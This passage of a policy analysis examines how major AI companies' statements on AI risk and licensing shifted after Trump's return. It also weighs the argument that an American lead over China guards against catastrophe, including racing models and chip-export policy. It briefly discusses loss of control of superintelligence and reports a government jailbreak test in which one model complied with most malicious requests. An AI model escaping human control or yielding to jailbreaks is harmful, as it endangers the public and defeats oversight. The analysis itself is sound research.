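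The other companies flattered Trump less. Amazon welcomed the plan without naming him. Microsoft's chief lobbyist, Fred Humphries, said "President Trump's plan" would speed up infrastructure and help workers learn new skills. According to Bloomberg Law, Microsoft declined to comment on the plan's instructions to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the part that might help the company most.

Anthropic, by comparison, praised the plan's work on infrastructure and safety testing, and looked forward to cooperation that gave "appropriate attention to catastrophic risks". The White House published this with the other compliments, so in July 2025 a company could praise the administration and mention catastrophe in the same statement. But talking about such risks could still draw criticism from the administration. That October David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of spreading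 fear in order to capture its regulators.

On 4 September 2025, Pichai, Satya Nadella and other technology leaders took turns thanking the president at a White House dinner. Two days earlier, a judge had ruled that Google did not have to sell its Chrome browser, even though it had illegally monopolised online search. Trump congratulated Pichai and blamed Biden for the lawsuit, although Trump's Justice Department had filed it in 2020. Pichai thanked the administration for a constructive dialogue.

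### What the companies had at stake

The government could help or hurt each company in several ways, most of which had nothing to do with AI safety.

| Company | Competition cases | Other interests |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Justice Department cases over search and advertising | Cloud contracts, permits for data centres |
| Microsoft | FTC investigation of its AI, cloud and software businesses | Software and cloud contracts, permits for data centres |
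| Amazon | FTC monopoly lawsuit | Tariffs on the goods it sells, military and intelligence contracts |
| Nvidia | Justice Department inquiry, reported in 2024 | Licences to sell chips in China, tariffs on imported hardware |

Being friendly to the administration did not reliably bring companies regulatory relief. FGS Global, a communications consultancy, described the antitrust signals in March 2025 as mixed. The Justice Department dropped its demand that Google sell its AI investments and asked only for notice of future ones. But the FTC kept investigating Microsoft and asked for documents about its data centres, software licences and ties to OpenAI. In September 2025 Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle a separate FTC case about Prime subscriptions. An executive could conclude that gifts were a waste of money, or that it was best to stay careful.

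These cases also gave the companies a legal reason to talk about American leadership. Amazon and Meta argued that the FTC's actions could hold back AI innovation because they invested more in it than almost anyone else. That argument depends on AI investment being good for the country, so it would be harder to make if a company's chief executive were also warning in interviews about human extinction.

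The companies' past dealings with the Biden administration had also become a problem. On 13 March 2025, the date on Google's reply about the AI Action Plan, Republican House Judiciary Committee chairman Jim Jordan wrote to leading AI companies, including all four in this report. According to FGS Global, he asked for information about their communications with the administration and whether officials had pressed them to censor lawful speech.

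Jordan was interested in censorship rather than catastrophic risk, and his letters came too late to have much effect on replies due two days later. But all four companies had promised the Biden White House in 2023 to study harms such as bias, and a suspicious congressman could see that as an agreement to control what AI says. Company lawyers would have had good reason to discourage any mention of those promises, including the parts about biological weapons.

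Amazon had the clearest warning of what could happen to a company that annoyed the president. In April 2025, after a news report that Amazon planned to show customers how much tariffs added to prices, the White House press secretary called the plan a hostile and political act, and Trump phoned Bezos. Amazon said the same day that it had never approved the idea for its main store and would not carry it out. The dispute was not about AI, but anyone at Amazon thinking of criticising the administration's AI policy would have remembered it.

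### Brad Smith's two hearings

The table compares what Brad Smith said on the same subjects at his Senate hearings under Biden and Trump.

| Subject | September 2023 | May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Approval before release | Licensing is "indispensable in certain high-risk scenarios" | "very careful not to have these preapproval requirements" |
| Oversight | An independent agency with "real and effective oversight" | Technical standards that industry helps to write |
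| Safety | "Let's keep AI under the control of people" | Machines should "help people become better" |
| China | A source of propaganda, and a place where American technology might help oppress people | A competitor in "a close race" for the world's customers |

In 2023, Smith had clearly thought about how a licence would work. According to the U.S. Senate transcript, Senator Jon Ossoff asked him whether it would cover training a model, selling it or using it. Smith said it should mostly be a licence to deploy. He compared a future model, "GPT-12", to a new Boeing aircraft, which the aviation regulator has to certify before an airline can fly it. He said a model would not be available to anyone until it could "pass through that gate".

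Twenty months later Senator Ted Cruz, who chaired the second hearing, asked the witnesses how harmful it would be to have a "heavy handed prior approval" process for AI. Sam Altman of OpenAI said it would be disastrous. Smith agreed and added that preapproval requirements, "including at state levels", would "really slow innovation in the country".

Cruz's question encouraged that answer. He had just described SB 1047 as a plan for a California DMV for AI models and claimed it had been "overwhelmingly defeated". None of the witnesses pointed out that the bill didn't require licences and that the legislature had passed it before Newsom vetoed it.

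Smith had also worried about delay in 2023, when he asked how to design licences "so that we don't have the Government slow everything down". He did not want rules that only a few big companies could meet. At the time he was discussing how to make licensing work, but in 2025 he treated delay as a reason not to require licences. He did not tell Cruz that he still wanted licences for frontier models, though he could have done so while objecting to broad European rules. Microsoft had changed its policy on licensing as well as its tone.

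In 2023, he called unprompted for safety brakes on AI that controlled critical infrastructure, so that the threats people feared would "remain part of science fiction". He also imagined an academic releasing a small open-source model that did only four things well, one of which might help somebody create the next pandemic virus. His 2025 written statement covers electricity, training, research funding, public data and exports, and does not contain the word "safety".

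Like Pichai, Smith left safety out of his prepared remarks but discussed it when asked. In 2025 he told Senator John Hickenlooper that Microsoft and OpenAI had a joint Deployment Safety Board, which decided whether a model was safe to release, and that Microsoft had a second board for its own applications. In a written answer to Senator Maria Cantwell, he supported the renamed AI Safety Institute and its efforts to "establish rigorous safety standards".

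Smith's position on China changed less than the word "race" suggests. He did not mention the country in his opening remarks in 2023, but Senator Josh Hawley asked whether Microsoft was "too entwined" with it and wanted the company to close its research centres there. Smith replied that China provided only 1.5% of Microsoft's revenue, and that American companies operating there were better off with an American data centre. When Nvidia's chief scientist, William Dally, warned that foreign buyers who could not get American chips would get them elsewhere, Smith said a company should still give up sales that would help someone abuse other people's rights.

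By 2025 he was more worried about losing the business. He said that 18% of people live in China and 4% in the United States, and that the other 78% would probably stay with whichever country's technology reached them first. He wanted the government to drop its numerical limits on AI chips for some 120 countries, including Switzerland, Poland and India, but he still supported rules to keep the chips in secure data centres and away from the wrong users. He had suggested much the same safeguard in 2023, when he said Nvidia might export chips to a trusted, licensed data centre that knew its customers, though he gave a different reason for exporting then.

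### How far was he following the government?

Smith was polite to those in power on both occasions. In 2023 he praised both senators' opening remarks and the White House commitments that Biden had obtained. In 2025 his written testimony praised four of Trump's executive orders, which were about AI research, permits, skilled trades and education rather than safety.

Smith's views differed from the administration's on some points. Cruz opened the hearing by attacking government "guidance documents" on AI and calling companies that supported them foolish. When Cantwell later asked whether the National Institute of Standards and Technology needed to set standards, Altman said he did not think so, but Smith said yes. When a Republican senator complained about wind and solar power, Smith said the country needed a variety of sources. In his written answers, he said that Microsoft saw no business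 case for more coal power, which Trump was promoting, and that outdated immigration rules were driving talented graduates out of the country.

These disagreements make it harder to believe that Smith was too frightened to mention licensing. He was willing to contradict the president's party on energy and immigration, which affect Microsoft's costs and hiring. Either he no longer wanted licences or he did not think they were worth an argument. However, he made the boldest of these remarks in written replies to Democrats, where few people would notice them.

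### Testing the political explanation

The dates fit the political explanation fairly well. Smith asked for licences in 2023, left them out of his essay just before Trump's inauguration and opposed them four months into the new term. Altman also proposed a licensing agency to the Senate in 2023 and rejected prior approval in 2025. Lima-Strong noticed that the witnesses were resisting regulation more forcefully than before. It seems unlikely that two companies independently stopped believing in the same policy just as the government turned against it.

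The executives' vocabulary is weaker evidence of the administration's influence than it looks. Google borrowed a phrase from JD Vance in its reply to the White House, which looks like imitation. But Smith took the phrase "AI race" from the hearing notice, as he said in his written statement. Talk of American leadership also predates Trump's return. In September 2023, Dally told the U.S. Senate that strict rules might drive the best developers abroad and that he wanted the country to "stay ahead".

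Trump's return therefore does little to explain how Nvidia talked about AI risk, since the company had already dismissed uncontrollable AI as science fiction when Biden was president. Huang's praise for Trump was new, but he was already confident about AI. If anything, Nvidia was more open to regulation in 2023, when Dally told a panel whose leaders wanted licensing that AI services in high-risk sectors might need "enhanced licensing and certification requirements".

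Google's opposition to SB 1047 also began months before Trump's election in 2024, so his election can't explain why the company resisted binding rules. It can explain why Google complained in 2025 about the attention paid to risk.

Politicians other than Trump had also turned against licensing. Right after the exchange about prior approval, Senator Brian Schatz, a Democrat, said he did not think anybody "even on this side of the dais" was proposing a European-style system. He still wanted some rules, and Altman agreed with him that self-regulation was not enough. If Democrats no longer wanted preapproval either, Smith was responding to a wider change in opinion as well as to a new president. Hawley and Blumenthal were exceptions, and Microsoft does not appear to have backed their testing bill.

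The political explanation therefore works best for Microsoft's rejection of licences and the warmth of Google's language. It explains much less about which laws Google was prepared to accept, and almost nothing about Nvidia's view of AI risk. Amazon's leaders had said very little about catastrophe before 2025, so there is hardly any change to explain.

### Changed minds or changed emphasis?

The companies' explanation is that they work with whichever government voters elect. Smith told the senators that Microsoft had 872 permit applications in more than 40 countries when he last checked. A company operating in that many countries can't deal only with governments it agrees with. He also credited both the Biden and Trump administrations with trying to speed up federal wetlands permits, which often took 18 to 24 months. On this account, executives emphasise whatever they and the current government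 both want, and nobody should read much into what they don't emphasise.

That is a reasonable defence of the gifts and compliments, and of leaving some subjects out, but not of Smith's answer to Cruz. Cooperating with Trump on electricity did not require Smith to speak against licences. Anthropic also cooperated, and FGS Global noted that it still asked the White House to preserve the AI Safety Institute and develop national security tests for AI.

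If companies fit their requests to the government of the day, as this defence implies, their enthusiasm for regulation under Biden in 2023 deserves as much suspicion as their enthusiasm for growth under Trump. Smith may have asked for licences because that was what powerful people wanted to hear. Microsoft published its licensing plan more than three months before Blumenthal and Hawley released theirs, which is some evidence against this. But the White House had already called in the heads of the leading AI companies, including Nadella, to discuss the dangers, so Microsoft knew what kind of proposal would be welcome.

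Smith's answer at the 2025 hearing is good evidence that he had stopped recommending licences, but little evidence of how worried he was about AI. Cruz asked only about the harm that regulation might do, and Smith did not say that AI had become safer or that a small open-source model could no longer help someone make a virus.

In 2023 Smith wanted an independent agency to decide which models could be released. The change of government might even have given him a sincere reason to drop that idea. In March 2025, as Bloomberg Law noted, Trump fired the FTC's two Democratic commissioners, leaving a supposedly independent agency entirely in Republican hands. Someone who still feared AI might not want to let a president who did this decide which companies could release a model. Smith never gave this reason, and he could hardly have done so in front of Cruz.

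## Is an American lead over China a safeguard against AI catastrophe?

Trump's return gave executives a reason to talk about beating China whether or not they feared AI. People who do fear it can say much the same thing by arguing that an American lead is a safeguard. The strongest version of this argument starts from the premise that someone will build AI powerful enough to cause a catastrophe. On this view, if American and Chinese developers get there at about the same time, neither side will dare to stop and check that its system is safe. If the Americans are a year or two ahead, they can slow down when the danger is greatest, fix the problems they find, and bargain with China over safety rules from a strong position.

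The argument needs five premises:

- someone will build very powerful AI whatever the United States does;
- China is close enough to get there first;
- the world would be safer if an American developer won;
- the winner would spend its lead on safety;
- hurrying to stay ahead adds less risk than it removes.

### Who makes the argument?

Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (May 2026) is probably the fullest argument from a company that an American lead would be a safeguard. Anthropic thinks the United States and its allies could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months if they stopped Chinese laboratories from getting American chips and copying American models. It warns that in a close race, companies would feel pressure to release models without proper testing, and governments would hesitate to regulate. Anthropic also fears that China's government would use powerful AI for repression and war, which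 would be a reason to want a lead even if nobody lost control of AI.

*The 'Oppenheimer Moment' That Looms Over Today's AI Leaders* (Pillay, 2025) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as feeling that almost every decision he makes is "balanced on the edge of a knife". As he describes it, humanity may lose control of AI if his company builds too fast, and authoritarian countries may win if it builds too slowly.

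Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a similar case in June 2024. He wrote that a healthy lead would let the United States "cash in" part of it to get safety right, for example by putting more work into alignment while AI was rapidly improving itself. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) quote and criticize this passage in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*.

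None of the four companies' chief executives appears to have publicly made the whole argument that an American lead over China is a safeguard against AI catastrophe. Hassabis and Manyika probably came closest of anyone at the four companies in their February 2025 blog post, but they did not say that democratic leadership would prevent a loss of control. That month, Hassabis warned Axios that a race makes AI harder to keep safe, which is close to the opposite view.

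The others mostly said that America must win. Google told the White House that a "pro-innovation approach" was essential to ensuring "that America's lead endures", in a passage quoted in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025). Brad Smith wanted American companies to win the world's customers. Nvidia argued that America wins by "sharing our technologies with the world", according to *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, Transformer's May 2026 history of the race story. These arguments are about trade and influence, and they don't depend on AI being dangerous.

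### Will someone build it anyway?

The case for the first premise is that many people are trying to build AGI. Rendall and colleagues cite a survey that found 72 AGI projects in 37 countries in 2020. They also expect that better algorithms will eventually make it possible to build superintelligence on widely available hardware. If they are right, no country can prevent superintelligence for ever.

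But the argument depends on someone else building such AI soon, even if the leading American companies slow down. Most of those 72 projects probably could not afford the data centres that frontier models now require. For the next few years, a handful of American and Chinese companies may decide whether such AI is built, and an agreement among them is easier to imagine than one among 72 projects.

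Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, offers the 1975 Asilomar conference as a precedent. Biologists had voluntarily stopped some experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, and at Asilomar they agreed to continue under strict guidelines. They paused a promising technology and then made it safer, but unlike AI companies, they did not have investors expecting a return on hundreds of billions of dollars.

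The two governments have some common ground. Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, compared 44 American and Chinese policy and company documents. They found at least moderate agreement on every major category of risk they tracked except privacy. They also note that the two countries had agreed to keep AI from controlling decisions about nuclear weapons.

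The study gives good reason to hold talks, but it is weak evidence that they would succeed. The strongest agreement was on subjects such as transparency, and it is much easier to agree that AI should be transparent than to agree not to build it. The researchers also collected the documents in April 2024, and one of their richest American sources was the Biden executive order that Trump later revoked.

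### How close is China?

DeepSeek released R1, a model that works through a problem step by step before answering, on the day of Trump's second inauguration. Abiri reports that it performed about as well as OpenAI's o1 and cost about $6 million to train, compared with roughly $100 million for American competitors, though he says the total development cost was probably much higher. DeepSeek used H800 chips, which were subject to American export restrictions.

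R1 was part of a wider trend. Abiri cites Stanford University's AI Index, which tracked Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare anonymous answers from two models and vote for the better one. The best American model's lead over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the gap shrank from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 during 2024. Some of the narrowing on MMLU was bound to happen because the best models were already close to the maximum score. Chatbot Arena has no maximum score, so this doesn't explain the narrowing there.

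By 2026, the American lead in computing power looked much bigger than the lead in models. Anthropic cites an analysis of Huawei's and Nvidia's product plans, which forecast that Huawei would produce 4% as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% as much in 2027. Another study it cites estimated that, with tighter restrictions, the United States would have about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector. In ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*, Chris McGuire argues that total computing power matters most, because a developer can partly make up for worse chips by using more of them.

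The 4% figure understates China's strength, since Chinese laboratories also use American chips they have bought, smuggled or rented abroad. Even so, Anthropic estimated in May 2026 that American models were at least several months ahead.

These figures create a problem for the argument, which holds only if China is close enough to win, since otherwise Americans have no reason to hurry, but far enough behind for a long American lead to be possible. Anthropic answers that China is weak in computing power but has kept up by evading export controls and by training its models on the answers of American ones, a practice called distillation. It argues that China would fall back if Washington stopped both.

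That answer may be right, but it weakens the case for moving fast. A laboratory that keeps up by copying the leader will find it hard to overtake it. If American developers slowed down, Chinese developers would soon have less to copy and would have to continue with fewer chips. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist who studies Chinese AI, doubts that Chinese developers depend so heavily on copying. In ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, he calls this dependence one of the paper's unfounded assumptions.

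### Is China racing to build AGI?

Rendall and colleagues quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, as concluding that the idea of China racing for superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke write in The Wire China that most of Beijing's influential policy advisers do not expect AGI soon, and that its leaders have not made AGI a national priority. China's leaders mainly want AI to help the economy move away from low-cost exports.

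Official plans mostly support his view. According to Transformer, China's main national AI strategy, AI+, is about spreading AI through existing industries and does not mention AGI or superintelligence. The Five-Year Plan of March 2026 says the country will "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence", but that is hardly a crash programme. The government has not gathered the country's computing power in one place, which a serious national attempt at AGI would probably require.

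Chinese companies are more ambitious than their government. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI. But they have less to spend than American companies. According to Transformer, Zhipu had raised roughly $2 billion, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI.

These three sources are not independent, because the Transformer article draws on a paper that its author wrote with Ó hÉigeartaigh, and Rendall and colleagues also rely on his work. All three depend heavily on public documents, and a government with a secret programme would not describe it in a Five-Year Plan. Beijing could also change its mind quickly if American models began to threaten its security. The evidence that China's government was not racing for AGI by mid-2026 is fairly good, but it can't show that China would stay out of a race.

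The American story of an AI race with China predates DeepSeek's R1. Transformer traces it to 2017, when China announced that it wanted to lead the world in AI by 2030. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told senators that restrictions on facial recognition could let Chinese competitors get ahead. R1 gave people who already believed in the race a vivid example. David Sacks said it proved that Trump had been right to revoke Biden's AI order, but Trump revoked the order on the day R1 came out, so he was unlikely to have been reacting to it.

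### Would an American winner be safer?

Anthropic's best evidence for this premise is how Chinese laboratories handle safety. In 2025 only three of the 13 leading laboratories in China had published any safety test results, and none had published results for CBRN weapons. When CAISI, the US government's testing centre, used a common jailbreak on a version of R1, the model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models tested. Chinese developers also often let anyone download their models, and users can then remove any safeguards.

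CAISI is part of a government that wants American AI to win, but a gap of 86 percentage points is too large to blame on a biased choice of questions. The gap is good evidence that American companies were doing more to prevent misuse. However, Meta had also released a powerful model that anyone could strip of its safeguards, so American developers are not always more careful.

The test provides much less evidence about loss of control. A model that refuses to help a terrorist might still pursue goals its developer did not intend, and nobody in either country knows how to rule that out for a superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues also point out that an American monopoly could empower a dictator at home, and that the Trump administration has shown little concern about whether a superintelligence would do what people want.

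Anthropic's other reason, that China would use AI for repression, is a strong one for many people, but it concerns who holds power after AI arrives. A repressive government can still be careful with a machine that might overthrow it. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke list several steps Beijing has taken on AI safety, including a proposed oversight system and a new association that works with foreign scientists. Anthropic replies that growing concern among Chinese researchers has not yet brought their labs up to American safety standards.

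### Would anyone spend the lead on safety?

An American lead protects people only if someone uses it to slow down. Rendall and colleagues criticize Aschenbrenner for not making clear how this would work. He assumed that the American government would want to use its lead to set up an international safety regime, but the government that took office seven months after he wrote wanted dominance.

Timing is another difficulty. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) reports that people who expect one country to dominate through AI think a small lead could become unbeatable once AI does most AI research. Aschenbrenner himself wrote that a lead of months might be decisive at that stage. But that is also when he wanted to use the lead for safety, and when the temptation to keep every month of it would be greatest.

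Abiri doubts that a lead would last long enough to be useful. He argues that researchers take their methods with them when they change jobs, that open models reveal much of what a laboratory has learned, and that intruders can steal secrets, as one did at OpenAI in 2023. *The Great AI Game*, a 2026 paper from the Austrian foreign policy institute oiip, says that open models have consistently closed the gap to the frontier within months. The Lowy Institute compares an AI lead to the American monopoly on the atomic bomb, which soon ended.

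Abiri's evidence comes from a period when people still did most AI research, so it may be a poor guide if AI takes over that work. Anthropic expects extra computing power to produce better algorithms, which would widen the gap. Aschenbrenner's argument also doesn't depend on a permanent lead, since a year might be enough if developers used it well. Abiri's objection is a stronger argument against politicians' promises of lasting dominance.

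Companies have a more immediate problem: their closest rivals are often American. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke say that the race to AGI is between companies in the United States. Helen Toner of Georgetown University told Pillay that AI teams had to skip steps several times to launch before a competitor. A company that is two years ahead of China but two weeks ahead of another company in San Francisco does not have two years to spend on safety. Only an agreement between the American companies, or a law binding them all, would give it that time.

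### An invented example

The last premise, that hurrying removes more risk than it adds, depends partly on arithmetic. The numbers in this example are invented, and nobody knows the real ones.

Suppose that the risk of catastrophe is 10% if America leads and 20% if China leads, and that America has a 70% chance of leading. The total risk is then 13% (0.7 × 10% + 0.3 × 20%). If hurrying raises America's chance of leading to 80%, the total risk falls to 12% (0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 20%).

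But hurrying may also make American AI more dangerous, because developers have less time to test it. America leads in 80% of cases, so each percentage point added to the risk of catastrophe when America leads adds 0.8 points to the total risk. An increase from 10% to 11.25% cancels the whole benefit of hurrying, and a larger increase makes hurrying harmful overall.

| Case | Chance America leads | Risk if America leads | Risk if China leads | Total risk |
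|---|---|---|---|---|
| No hurry | 70% | 10% | 20% | 13% |
| Haste, with no added danger | 80% | 10% | 20% | 12% |
| Haste makes American AI slightly riskier | 80% | 11.25% | 20% | 13% |
| China hurries too, and both become riskier | 80% | 12% | 22% | 14% |
| No hurry, and better American safety work | 70% | 8% | 20% | 11.6% |

The last row shows that making American AI two percentage points safer would help more than raising America's chance of leading by ten points. The result depends on the numbers assumed. If a Chinese lead carried a 40% risk, haste would reduce the total risk from 19% to 16%, and American-led risk could rise by up to 3.75 points before the benefit disappeared. People who think Chinese AI would be far more dangerous therefore have a much better case for hurrying than people who think it would be only a little worse.

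The example also assumes that haste greatly affects who leads. Abiri questions this too, because he thinks well-designed rules barely slow companies down and sometimes help them. Most of the research he cites is about environmental regulation, so it may not apply to AI. But if scrapping a safety rule raised America's chance of leading only from 70% to 71%, the total risk would fall by 0.1 percentage points. An increase of about 0.14 points in American-led risk would cancel that reduction.

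### A model of rivals cutting safety

The example leaves out how one side's haste affects the other's. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a paper from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, models that problem with several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between zero and a maximum µ. Each team then chooses a safety level s, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety.

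A team's score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 0, the team does not mind who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

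When the teams know each other's capabilities, the important number is the gap between the best two, which the researchers call Δ. Suppose the leader chooses safety s. The second team can overtake it only by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ, and its AI would then work with a probability of about s − Δ. If the second team stays behind, it can expect a value of s(1 − e) from the leader's AI. Overtaking is not worth the risk as long as s − Δ is no greater than s(1 − e), which simplifies to:

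s ≤ Δ / e

So the leader can choose a safety level equal to its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. A bigger lead allows more safety, as Anthropic and Aschenbrenner say, but enmity matters just as much. With a lead of 0.4 and enmity of 0.5, the leader can choose a safety level of 0.8, which leaves a 20% risk of disaster. If enmity doubles to 1, the safety level falls to 0.4 and the risk rises to 60%. The leader would have to double its lead to bring the risk back to 20%. Governments that build support for a lead by telling people the rival is a mortal threat may lose some of the safety they hoped to gain.

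The number of teams matters too. If µ and e are both 1 and the teams know each other's capabilities, the average risk of disaster in the model is about 67% with two teams and 83% with five. Halving the enmity between two teams cuts the risk from 67% to about 42%. With two teams, the risk is 50% rather than 67% if neither knows anyone's capability, including its own, because they can't tell when the race is close. These percentages follow from the model's assumptions and are not forecasts.

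Ding cites this model as a reason to doubt that a large American lead would be safer. He quotes a finding that extra teams can sometimes reduce the danger when each team knows only its own capability. But that finding concerns the number of teams, not the size of the lead, and the model's formula for the lead supports Anthropic's position. Critics can find better arguments in the model's treatment of enmity and in its assumption that the rival that matters is the second-best team, which in 2026 was probably American.

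### Provoking the race

Abiri argues that the United States and China each drop safety rules for fear that the other will get ahead, which leaves both less safe. His title plays on the nuclear doctrine of mutually assured destruction. As an example, he cites China's removal of a general licensing requirement from its draft rules on generative AI in 2023. But Beijing kept its security assessments and its controls on political content, and it may simply have wanted economic growth, so the example only modestly supports his theory.

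Abiri's argument also applies to some supporters of a lead more than others. He disputes the belief that a country must give up safety rules to win. Google came fairly close to that belief when it complained to the White House about disproportionate attention to risk. Anthropic wanted both a lead and government-required safety tests, and Abiri's case against deregulation doesn't count against that position.

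Rendall and colleagues go further. They think a race would be dangerous even with good rules at home, because a rival might overtake the United States, the race might cause a war, or humanity might lose control of AI. They think a preventive war is unlikely for now, since both countries have nuclear weapons and most politicians treat superintelligence as science fiction. But a government might take the risk if it saw its rival's AI rapidly improving itself. In the invented example, haste lowered the total risk by one percentage point, so a one-point increase in the chance of a catastrophic war would cancel the benefit.

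Taiwan makes the danger more concrete because it produces a large share of the world's advanced chips and China claims it. *The Real Stakes of the AI Race*, by the research firm Rhodium Group, warns that a cornered China would look for ways to pressure the United States, possibly including in the Taiwan Strait.

A race could also begin because people in Washington keep saying it already has. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, was at a conference in Shanghai when the White House published its AI Action Plan. She told Transformer that a Chinese participant said the plan's opening line, about a race for global dominance, made life very hard for people in China who wanted safety guardrails. This is one person's remark, but it describes the effect the critics predict.

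Supporters of a lead reply that restraint would be worse. The National Institute for Public Policy, an American defence think tank, argues that China knows it is behind in models and chips, so it gains if everyone else slows down while it speeds up. The institute compares an AI agreement with the arms limits that Germany evaded after the First World War. Unlike missiles, AI is a general technology with no obvious unit for inspectors to count. Rendall and colleagues also say that AI is hard to count, and conclude that governments could misjudge each other's strength and end up at war by mistake.

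Anthropic, in a more conciliatory reply, supports safety talks with Chinese experts but thinks they are most likely to succeed when the United States is well ahead. That is plausible, because a government that knows it can't win has less to lose by agreeing to limits. Ding thinks the restrictions needed to create such a lead would damage cooperation. Both effects could be real, and there has been too little negotiation to tell which is stronger.

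Some critics reject the idea of a race. Lawfare says that competition in AI has no finish line, and Foreign Affairs' *The Myth of the AI Race* denies that either country can achieve true dominance. Ding argues from history that general-purpose technologies change armies and economies slowly. Electricity took decades to transform militaries, so a country that is first with a new model may gain little from it at once. This is the critics' best reason to stay calm about Chinese progress, but it has become less persuasive as AI progress has sped up. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, which makes it riskier to assume that AI will spread as slowly as electricity did.

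### Does the argument replace catastrophe or presuppose it?

Taken literally, the argument only makes sense if AI could cause a catastrophe, since otherwise there would be no dangerous moment at which to slow down. Amodei signed the extinction statement, so he can make this argument without contradicting himself.

Amadori and colleagues sort opinions about advanced AI into three groups. In the dominance view, the first country to build superintelligence will control it and gain overwhelming power over all others. In the extinction view, nobody will be able to control it. In the replacement view, AI will take over many human jobs but leave the economic and political order roughly as it is.

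The lead-as-safeguard argument falls between the first two positions, because it assumes that people can learn to control superintelligence if they have enough time. That assumption is reasonable but narrow, since a lead isn't needed to prevent an accident if control is easy, and a two-year lead is not much help if control would take 20 years.

The competitiveness framing that Smith and Nvidia used fits the replacement view much better, because its worst outcome is a loss of markets and influence rather than a catastrophe. For them, losing to China would mean that other countries bought Chinese technology. Some of Trump's advisers thought the same way. Sacks defined winning as a world that runs on American technology, and Transformer quotes the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan calling the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction" that events had effectively proved wrong.

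The two versions are easy to confuse because both end in the same slogan. A politician can use the urgency of the first, in which the fate of humanity may be at stake, to argue for the policies of the second, such as fewer rules and more exports.

Even people who take the risk of catastrophe into account can use the argument to accept a higher risk. Dan Hendrycks, whose organisation published the extinction statement, warned about this in a 2025 strategy paper with Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang. In a passage that Rendall and colleagues quote, the three feared that officials might tolerate "a double-digit risk of losing control" if they found falling behind a rival unacceptable.

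Google is the hardest of the four companies to classify. Hassabis and Manyika clearly had both democratic leadership and loss of control in mind, but Google's reply to the White House left out loss of control, the danger a lead would help with most.

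## Do business interests explain the change better than rivalry with China?

Chip exports are a good test of the four companies' talk of beating China. A company that mainly wanted to keep China behind should accept limits on its own sales there. One that mainly wanted to protect its income should oppose those limits but object much less to limits on other companies' sales.

### The AI Diffusion rule

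On 15 January 2025, five days before Biden left office, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security published the AI Diffusion rule, formally titled *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). The rule put countries into three tiers. Close allies could buy advanced chips fairly freely, and rivals such as China and Russia could not buy them at all. Most countries were in the middle tier. According to Digital Policy Alert, buyers in that tier without special American approval faced a cap of 50,000 chips per country, which a government could double by signing an agreement with Washington. The rule also restricted exports of some model weights.

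Earlier controls already stopped Nvidia from selling its best chips to China, so the rule mostly affected sales to other countries. A company could therefore oppose it and still want China kept behind. But the middle tier was partly meant to stop Chinese buyers from getting chips through third countries, and a company worried about China should have discussed that.

Nvidia said in its statement that the rule only posed as an "anti-China" measure, would do nothing for American security, and covered technology already found in gaming computers. Nvidia's *2026 Annual Report* (2026), where a misleading description could lead investors to sue, instead described the same rule as a worldwide licensing requirement on the company's data-centre products, and gave three of the most powerful as examples.

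Microsoft's objection was narrower, since Brad Smith wanted to drop the numerical caps but keep the security standards for data centres. In Microsoft's *The Trump administration can avoid a strategic misstep*, he complained that customers in middle-tier countries no longer trusted that Microsoft would have enough computing power for them. His version would have removed the limits on Microsoft's growth while keeping the standards, which a large company could most easily afford to meet. It was also a reasonable answer to smuggling, which NVIDIA's statement did not mention.

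Google also complained about the burden on American cloud companies, but wanted the Commerce Department to use AI to monitor supply chains and catch smugglers.

The Trump administration rescinded the rule in May 2025, just before companies had to comply. Officials said the rule would have "stifled American innovation" and damaged diplomatic relations, according to Nextgov's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025).

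### Nvidia's sales to China

Nvidia's direct sales to China are a better test. The United States began restricting exports of Nvidia's most powerful chips to China in 2022 and tightened the limits in October 2023. Nvidia could still sell its weaker H20 chip there without a licence.

On 9 April 2025 the Trump administration told Nvidia that the H20 needed a licence too. Nvidia (2025) had sold $4.6 billion of H20s that quarter before the change, and took a $4.5 billion charge for stock and orders it no longer expected to use. Three months later the government said it would approve licences. It granted some in August, and officials said they expected the government to receive at least 15% of the revenue. Nvidia reported sales of about $60 million under those licences in its annual report, so a 15% share would have been about $9 million.

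In December 2025 Trump went further and agreed to let Nvidia sell China the H200, which the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026) describes as Nvidia's second-best AI chip. The government wanted 25% of the proceeds this time. JD Supra explains that in January 2026 the government stopped presuming it would refuse such exports and began to consider each application separately. Every H200 has to enter the United States for inspection before going to China, so the government collects its share through a tariff.

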